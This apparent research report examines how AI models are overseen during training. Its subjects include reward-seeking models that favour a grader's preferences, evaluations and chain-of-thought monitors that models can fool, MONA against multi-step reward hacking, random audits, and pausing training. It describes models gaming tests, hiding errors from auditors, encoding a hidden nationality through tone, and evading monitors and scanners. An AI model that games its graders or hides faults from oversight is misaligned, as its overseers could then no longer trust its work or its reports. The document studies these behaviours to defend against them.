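The late checkpoint may follow the grader's preferences more because it recalls them more readily. On the ten added tasks, the share of the longest-reasoning runs that mentioned the preferences from the documents rose from about 1% at the early checkpoint to 11% at the late one. On the original four evaluations, the models' reasoning dealt almost entirely with the grader's preferences rather than the other party's.

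To test this explanation, the researchers looked only at runs in which the model had correctly recalled a preference, and the average gap still grew. But this check kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's runs on each of the ten added tasks, and none on several of them. Reward-seeking may also improve recall of the grader's preferences. The researchers had trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, each to please one party, and when they questioned these versions, each recalled its own party's preferences best.

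A related possibility is that a grader is more closely connected with programming than a company's leadership is, so a model that thinks harder about code will think of the grader more. The researchers suggest comparing the grader with Python's official style guide, which is closer still to programming, but they haven't run this comparison. They think the ten added tasks make this explanation less likely because those tasks deal with moral conflicts, though the model still had to write code in every one.

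The models might also have noticed that the documents were fake. To check, the researchers had other models search about 80,000 runs for signs of doubt, then read the most suspicious ones themselves. They found one run in which a model considered whether the planted information was a red herring. This suggests that the models rarely wrote down such doubts, but the search would have missed a model that doubted the documents without saying so.

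Training on the documents produces a new model, but the researchers want to draw conclusions about the old one. Subtracting one copy's rate from the other's mostly cancels side effects that both copies share, but it may not cancel those that depend on the documents' content. The researchers did not broadly compare the models on unrelated prompts before and after training. Each figure also comes from a single trained copy. When they repeated one setting five times with a smaller model and an earlier version of the method, the results differed by at most 6 points. That probably understates the variation, because the five training sets shared most of their documents, but 6 points is still much smaller than the late checkpoint's difference of 78.

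The o3 checkpoints had received no safety training, so the 87% is not an estimate for any product people use. Safety training might teach a model to put users or its developer first, but OpenAI's released version of gpt-oss-120b leaned towards the grader, and GPT-5.5, which had received safety training, did so in some of the prompt experiments. The evidence for a rise during training comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short tasks.

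Even if the measure is right, it doesn't show why a model follows its grader. The model might treat the grader's approval as a goal in itself, or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to itself. Both would produce the same gap. The distinction matters because the second kind of model would have no reason to please a grader that could no longer affect it. Researchers could try to separate the two by planting opposite beliefs about whether the grader has any power over the model's future, rather than about what the grader likes.

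### What a good honesty score shows

Many safety evaluations put a model in a situation where lying would help, then score it well if it tells the truth. A reward-seeking model that recognises such an evaluation will tell the truth, much as a yes-man speaks frankly once he learns that his manager likes frankness. The score then shows how the model behaves when it believes the grader rewards honesty.

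A developer may learn little from such a score, as an example shows. Suppose an honest model keeps its promises in 95% of runs, whatever it believes about the grader. Suppose also that a reward-seeking model, like the late o3 checkpoint, keeps 91% of its promises when it expects a reward for honesty, but only 13% when it expects a reward for completion. A developer who doesn't know which model she has can compare how likely each is to produce the results she sees.

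| What the developer sees | Chance with the honest model | Chance with the reward-seeking model | Odds in favour of the honest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One kept promise, when the model expects a reward for honesty | 95% | 91% | 1.04 to 1 |
| Twenty kept promises in a row, when it expects a reward for honesty | 36% | 15% | 2.4 to 1 |
| One kept promise, when it expects a reward for completion | 95% | 13% | 7.3 to 1 |

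The 95% figure is invented, and real runs are not fully independent. But she learns more from a single run under the second belief than from twenty under the first. Adding ordinary scenarios doesn't help much if the model recognises all of them as tests of honesty.

Evaluations that reward honesty are still useful for finding failures. If a model lies even when it expects a penalty for lying, the developer has learned something important, whatever the cause. A reward-seeking model may also behave well as long as it believes a competent grader is watching, but the developer will struggle to predict what it will do on work nobody can check.

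Training against the failures may not solve this, since a reward-seeking model may learn only that graders check promises in this sort of task. Højmark and colleagues cite, as preliminary support, an earlier study in which training against deception carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders. Their o3 experiment included no honesty training, so it doesn't test the idea directly.

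The developer can use the document method to test the second belief, but a gap is easier to interpret than the absence of one. The researchers had to revise their documents and training settings many times before the method worked reliably, and even then the models often failed to recall the documents on more complex tasks. A more capable model might also recognise the planted beliefs as false and hide its response to them. So if the developer measures no gap in a new model, she can't yet tell whether it ignores its grader or has forgotten or rejected what the documents said.

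## Feedback arrangements that are harder to game

A developer who has a good way of detecting a fault can train on its results, which should make the fault rarer, or keep them out of training and use them to measure how often the fault still occurs. Doing both with the same signal is hard. Suppose a checking program catches 80% of the changes in which a coding assistant suppresses an error message. It flags 40 changes in 1,000, so the developer estimates that the true number is 50. She then trains the assistant against the program, and the number of flags falls to 4. If the program still catches 80%, only 5 bad changes remain. If training removed only the kinds the program could detect, the 10 it was already missing are still there, which makes 14. If the assistant now suppresses messages in a way the program doesn't recognise, there could still be 50. To find out which, she needs a signal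 she hasn't trained on.

### Held-out checks

A held-out check is one whose results never affect the reward. The full set of tests that Wen and colleagues ran was a held-out check, but OpenAI's A/B test of the GPT-4o update was not, because it relied partly on the kind of ratings used in training.

A held-out check should also measure something different from the training signal. If a developer splits a test suite at random and trains a coding assistant on one half, the other half will show whether the assistant has memorised particular tests, but it won't reveal faults that no test in the suite covers. If the assistant is working on backup software, for example, she would learn more by restoring a backup, or by asking a maintainer whether he would merge the change.

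Information can leak from the check even if the developer never trains on it. Suppose she scores 20 versions of the assistant and releases the one with the highest score. If all 20 are equally good, and chance typically moves each score by 2 points, the winner will look about 3.7 points better than it is. Scoring the winner again on new cases removes this error. If she also reads the failures and adjusts the training to fix them, she gradually turns the check into a training signal. So to keep a check held out, she has to keep collecting new cases that she can't use to improve the model.

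Like an honesty test, a held-out check is less useful if the model recognises it as a test. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news article, describes an OpenAI study of how often six models wrote that they suspected they were being evaluated. Depending on the model, this happened in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, but in 4.6% to 23.5% of the episodes examined from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

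### Keeping written reasoning from the graders

A model's written reasoning can serve as a held-out signal too, as it did when METR investigated the July incident. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, gives early guidelines for reinforcement learning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that one guideline is to hide a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders. If a grader marks a model down for writing that it plans to cheat, the model can recover the points by not cheating or by cheating without saying so.

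*CoT Monitoring* (2025) provides some of the evidence for monitoring a model's reasoning. While OpenAI was training its then most advanced model, researchers had the older GPT-4o read the new model's reasoning on coding tasks. GPT-4o detected reward hacking much better than a monitor that saw only actions and outputs. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* also describes monitoring reasoning as potentially far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone, but warns that changes in training methods, data or scale could undermine it.

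A model's reasoning can also mislead its monitor. Exame reports that in a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of GPT-6 Astra's violations when it saw only the record of actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. The monitor may have accepted plausible excuses, but nobody has explained the difference, and the published figures don't include the number of records. A developer could run the monitor both ways and investigate whenever either raises an alarm. In this simulation, that would have kept the misses to 19% at most, though with more false alarms.

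Keeping reasoning away from graders is difficult in practice. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8% of the written reasoning to the reward function. The error affected three Claude models and went unnoticed for a long time.

The damage from such an error may also be hard to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, which discusses a similar mistake at OpenAI, gives a hypothetical example in which a model mentions a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected runs and the grader marks down only those runs. The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal while its score on a general test of monitoring stayed the same. The review puts the chance that the OpenAI models had learned to leave out such statements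 at roughly 3%. It also warns that training on outputs alone can change how a model writes its reasoning, so hiding the reasoning from graders may not be enough.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that monitoring models through their reasoning will get harder as they become more capable. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can increase a model's control over what it writes, and stronger base models can do more without writing anything down. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

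Models in the *PRIME* experiment became more accurate when a grader judged their reasoning as well as their answers, so a developer who keeps the reasoning from graders gives up some effective training. The developer can keep part of that benefit by asking the model to submit a proof or explanation with its answer, and grading that instead of its reasoning.

### Rewarding a forecast instead of the result

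Held-out checks and monitors help a developer notice gaming. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method that removes the reward for one kind of gaming, which it calls multi-step reward hacking, even if nobody notices it. In multi-step reward hacking, two or more actions together earn a high score that none of them would earn alone. For example, a coding assistant might write very easy tests and then sloppy code that passes them.

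Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such plans because it gives the first action credit for rewards that arrive later. At step i, where the situation is s_i, it favours the action a_i that maximises

r(s_i, a_i) + the expected sum of γ^(j−i) · r(s_j, a_j) over all later steps j

where r is the reward for a step and γ, a number up to 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, favours the action that maximises

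r_I(s_i, a_i) + r_A(s_i, a_i)

Here r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. She makes the forecast without seeing what the action leads to. The model can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps look useful to her in advance.

Suppose the assistant can write easy tests or thorough ones, and both kinds are valid and earn 0.9. Its code will then earn 1 for passing all of the easy tests, or 0.6 for passing 60% of the thorough ones.

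| | Easy tests | Thorough tests |
|---|---|---|
| What ordinary reinforcement learning credits to writing the tests | 0.9 + 1 = 1.9 | 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 |
| What MONA credits if the overseer judges only whether the tests are valid | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| What MONA credits if she also expects thorough tests to be worth an extra 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

An overseer removes the advantage of easy tests even if she never thinks about thoroughness, but she has to recognise the value of thorough tests to teach the assistant to prefer them.

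Farquhar and colleagues also prove a theorem about what they call control incentives. An agent has a control incentive over something if it could earn more reward by controlling it directly. When an ordinary agent chooses an action, it has a control incentive over the current situation, the current reward and all later situations and rewards. A MONA agent has one only over the current situation, its immediate reward and the overseer's approval of this action. The proof is short because later rewards don't appear in MONA's objective. The agent still has a reason to mislead the overseer about the action she is judging. The theorem also describes only what this training rewards, so a model could still carry out a multi-step hack because of a habit or goal it acquired elsewhere.

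### The test-writing experiment

The researchers trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, on simple Python problems in two steps:

1. The model writes 10 tests. Another model scores them from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they cover.
2. The model writes a program, which earns a score from 0 to 1 for the share of those tests it passes.

The researchers trained the model ten times with ordinary reinforcement learning and ten times with MONA. Both methods used the same scores and differed only in whether the program's score also counted towards writing the tests. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but too simple, then programs that passed them without solving the whole problem. Its training score was high, but its programs did badly on good held-out tests. With MONA, the training score was lower but the programs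 did better on the held-out tests, so a developer who compared only training scores would have chosen the worse model.

To leave room for improvement, the researchers had told the model that it was a bad programmer and should write incorrect solutions. They think this affected what it explored during training, so the experiment doesn't show how often an ordinary coding assistant would learn this trick.

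In a second experiment, a model first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten version to decide whether to approve the loan. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to reveal the nationality through its tone, making the same finances sound healthy for a Welsh applicant and worrying for an English one. With MONA, changing the nationality did not change the decisions, and the model did about as well as it could without that information.

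### Where MONA stops working

MONA doesn't prevent a model from gaming a single step. If the overseer likes flattery, a flattering answer still earns her approval. In the test-writing task, the model could also write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected output. Farquhar and colleagues think such tricks are usually easier to catch. They advise developers to make each step no larger than an overseer can judge accurately, which would rule out treating a whole software project as one step.

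MONA may also make a model less capable. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players at first thought it was a blunder, so an overseer would probably have marked it down. To avoid bad surprises, MONA also gives up good ones like this. The researchers don't recommend it for today's systems.

The method fails if approval depends on what actually happens. In a version of the loan experiment, a fixed copy of the model made the decision, which the researchers used to score the rewritten application. The model learned to influence the copy through its tone, and nationality affected the decisions again. An expert forecaster can cause the same problem. If the overseer asks traders to bet on how well a loan decision will score, the traders may notice the hidden nationality and predict a high score, leading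 her to approve the trick. She has to ask whether the plan is good, because a forecast of the score will be high for any trick that works.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) re-examines a third experiment from the original paper. In a small grid world, an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the task when it detects the box going in. The agent can cheat by blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes. The preprint is independent, but its main comparison uses data the original team released, not a new full-length training run. It confirms that the ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time, while the MONA agent never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

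That MONA agent had a perfect overseer. Heath also tried overseers that had learned from examples. With the best of these, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that rarely achieves anything has little chance to cheat. Most of the results come from single runs of at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. The learned overseers also used predictions of whether the agent would cheat, so somebody had to know about the trick beforehand, and MONA is meant for cases where nobody does.

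### Random deep audits

A developer can use quick reviews for most changes and choose a few at random for a deep audit, in which an expert reads the full log and tests the change for as long as necessary. Audits can catch faults that a hurried reviewer would miss. The number of audits needed depends on how much the assistant gains by hiding a fault.

Suppose a hidden error earns 1 point if nobody finds it and loses 10 points if somebody does. An audit finds 80% of the hidden errors it examines, and the developer audits a share a of all changes. The chance of catching any one error is then 0.8a, so the average gain from hiding it is

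(1 − 0.8a) · 1 − 0.8a · 10 = 1 − 8.8a

This falls below zero when a is more than 1 / 8.8, or about 11.4%. In general, hiding stops paying when

a > G / (d · (G + L))

where G is the gain from an undetected error, L is the loss from a detected one, and d is the share of errors that an audit finds.

| Share of hidden errors that an audit finds | Loss if caught | Share of work to audit |
|---|---|---|
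| 80% | 10 | 11% |
| 80% | 1 | 63% |
| 40% | 10 | 23% |
| 20% | 10 | 45% |
| 5% | 10 | Even auditing everything is not enough |

A bigger penalty reduces the number of audits needed. With a penalty of 100 points, auditing 1.2% of the work would be enough. But a mistaken accusation would also deduct 100 points for an honest change, which could teach the assistant to avoid difficult tasks.

The calculation assumes that an assistant which doesn't hide its error gets 0. If it instead loses half a point for admitting the error, hiding remains the better choice until the developer audits more than 1.5 / 8.8, or 17%, of the work. She can therefore audit less if she doesn't penalise admissions.

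Deep audits take a lot of time. A team that handles 1,000 changes a month would have to audit 114 of them, which at half a day each would occupy about three engineers full-time. The team also has to choose which changes to audit unpredictably, because if it audits only changes to the payment system, the audit rate everywhere else is zero.

These figures are invented, and developers would have to measure their own. They can estimate d by planting errors, but only for the kinds of error that people think to plant. The calculation shows which behaviour the scores favour on average. Measuring how quickly a model learns from such rare penalties would require an experiment.

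### How audits can teach evasion

An employee may behave better because she has heard that audits exist, but a model that learns only from its reward has to be penalised during training for an audit to change its behaviour. The penalty makes the audit a training signal, so the audit's results become less reliable as a measurement.

Suppose the 80% is an average over two kinds of hidden error. Eight in ten leave a trace in the log, which auditors always find, and two in ten leave no trace. If the developer audits 15% of changes, hiding an error that leaves a trace earns an average of 0.85 − 1.5 = −0.65 points, while hiding one that leaves no trace earns a full point. The overall average is −0.32, so the penalty appears to deter hiding errors. But training makes the errors with traces rarer and the others more common. Eventually auditors find nothing, and the developer can't tell whether the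 assistant has stopped hiding errors or hides only those that leave no trace. An agreement penalty that relies on an imperfect detector has the same weakness.

Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using weak antibiotics, which select for resistant bacteria. They imagine an agent that sends malicious code and, after training against a scanner, learns to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. In their loan experiment, a monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and the ordinary model hid the nationality in its tone. The model seems to have learned this mostly from the reward for accurate decisions rather than from the monitor, because it did the same in a run where the researchers had accidentally reversed the penalty. It probably tended not to mention nationality even before training. Williams and colleagues have more direct evidence of the effect,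 since their booking assistant learned subtler manipulation after a filter removed the obvious kind from its training data.

A developer can set aside some randomly chosen audits for measurement and never train on the results. In these audits, the auditors should also use methods that the training audits don't, such as running the program for a week. Small samples limit what the developer can learn. If 30 such audits find nothing, as many as 10% of changes could still contain a fault that the auditors would have found.

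### Reviewers with different blind spots

Independent reviewers help catch faults that the assistant and its usual reviewers both overlook. If the assistant checks its own work and leaves 100 faults, a second copy with the same blind spots might find only 10. An outside reviewer who misses 40% of all faults, independently of which ones the assistant misses, would find about 60. A less skilled reviewer can therefore be more useful than a better one who shares the assistant's blind spots.

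Reviewers can lose their independence when they read the assistant's account of its work. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI of how agents send reviewers an explanation along with the code. Even sharp reviewers tend to accept the stated intention. As agents write more of a project's tests, the tests also come to share the blind spots they are meant to catch. The researchers based their picture of a typical AI company on public documents, so they show how review could fail but not how often it does. As a simple precaution, the reviewer can record a first verdict before reading the explanation. This takes longer, and she may waste time working out something the explanation would have told her.

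AISI warns that models from the same family may share blind spots, according to Exame. In its simulation, one OpenAI model monitored another. For a time, OpenAI asked AISI to use only OpenAI's models to process the full reasoning, and AISI says this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. The simulation doesn't show whether another company's model would have caught more. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so their mistakes are probably not fully independent either.

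A developer's own staff may also have reasons to want a release to go ahead. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) argues that outside evaluators need deep and lasting access to a company's models and records, partly to check that training has not rewarded a model for undermining its developer's controls. METR could not look into training after the July incident.

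In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months, with access to training data and copies of models from different stages of training. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two reports, but can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the scheme but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. It is too early to say whether the assessors will find faults that OpenAI missed.

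### Stopping to investigate

When a check reveals a fault, a developer who stops training can look for the cause with the reruns and incident reviews described earlier, and fix an impossible task or an unclear instruction. Penalising the fault and continuing training is often quicker, but it may hide the fault without removing its cause, and it changes the model she would need to study.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused limited internal use of a model built for long tasks after staff saw failures that its evaluations had not covered. OpenAI used the failures to design new evaluations, trained the model further and added a monitor that looks at whole sequences of actions. It then restored limited access.

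To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small number of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. This shows that the company had learned from those failures, but it is weaker evidence of how the safeguards would handle new ones, because OpenAI had designed them with such failures in mind.

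Training a fault out of a model can be worse than discarding the model, because the model may learn to hide the fault instead. Suppose half of all training runs produce a model that hides errors, and a monitor flags 80% of these models and none of the honest ones. Out of 100 runs, 50 honest models and 10 dishonest ones pass, so one in six of the models that pass is dishonest. If the developer discards every flagged model and starts again without trying to satisfy the monitor, that share stays the same. If she instead trains the 40 flagged models until the monitor no longer flags them, some will become honest and others will learn to evade it. This gives a lower share of dishonest models than discarding does only if fewer than one in six of the 40 learn to evade the monitor. The developer usually won't know how many will, and discarding a large model wastes a very expensive training run.

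Stopping has drawbacks even when the developer keeps the model. OpenAI acknowledges in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its releases are slowed by its new requirements, which have included pausing training and holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Staff may also decide that a warning can wait, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's September guidelines call for urgent alerts that contact the person on call and pause the affected run automatically. Staff would then have to decide whether to restart the run, rather than whether to stop it as in June.
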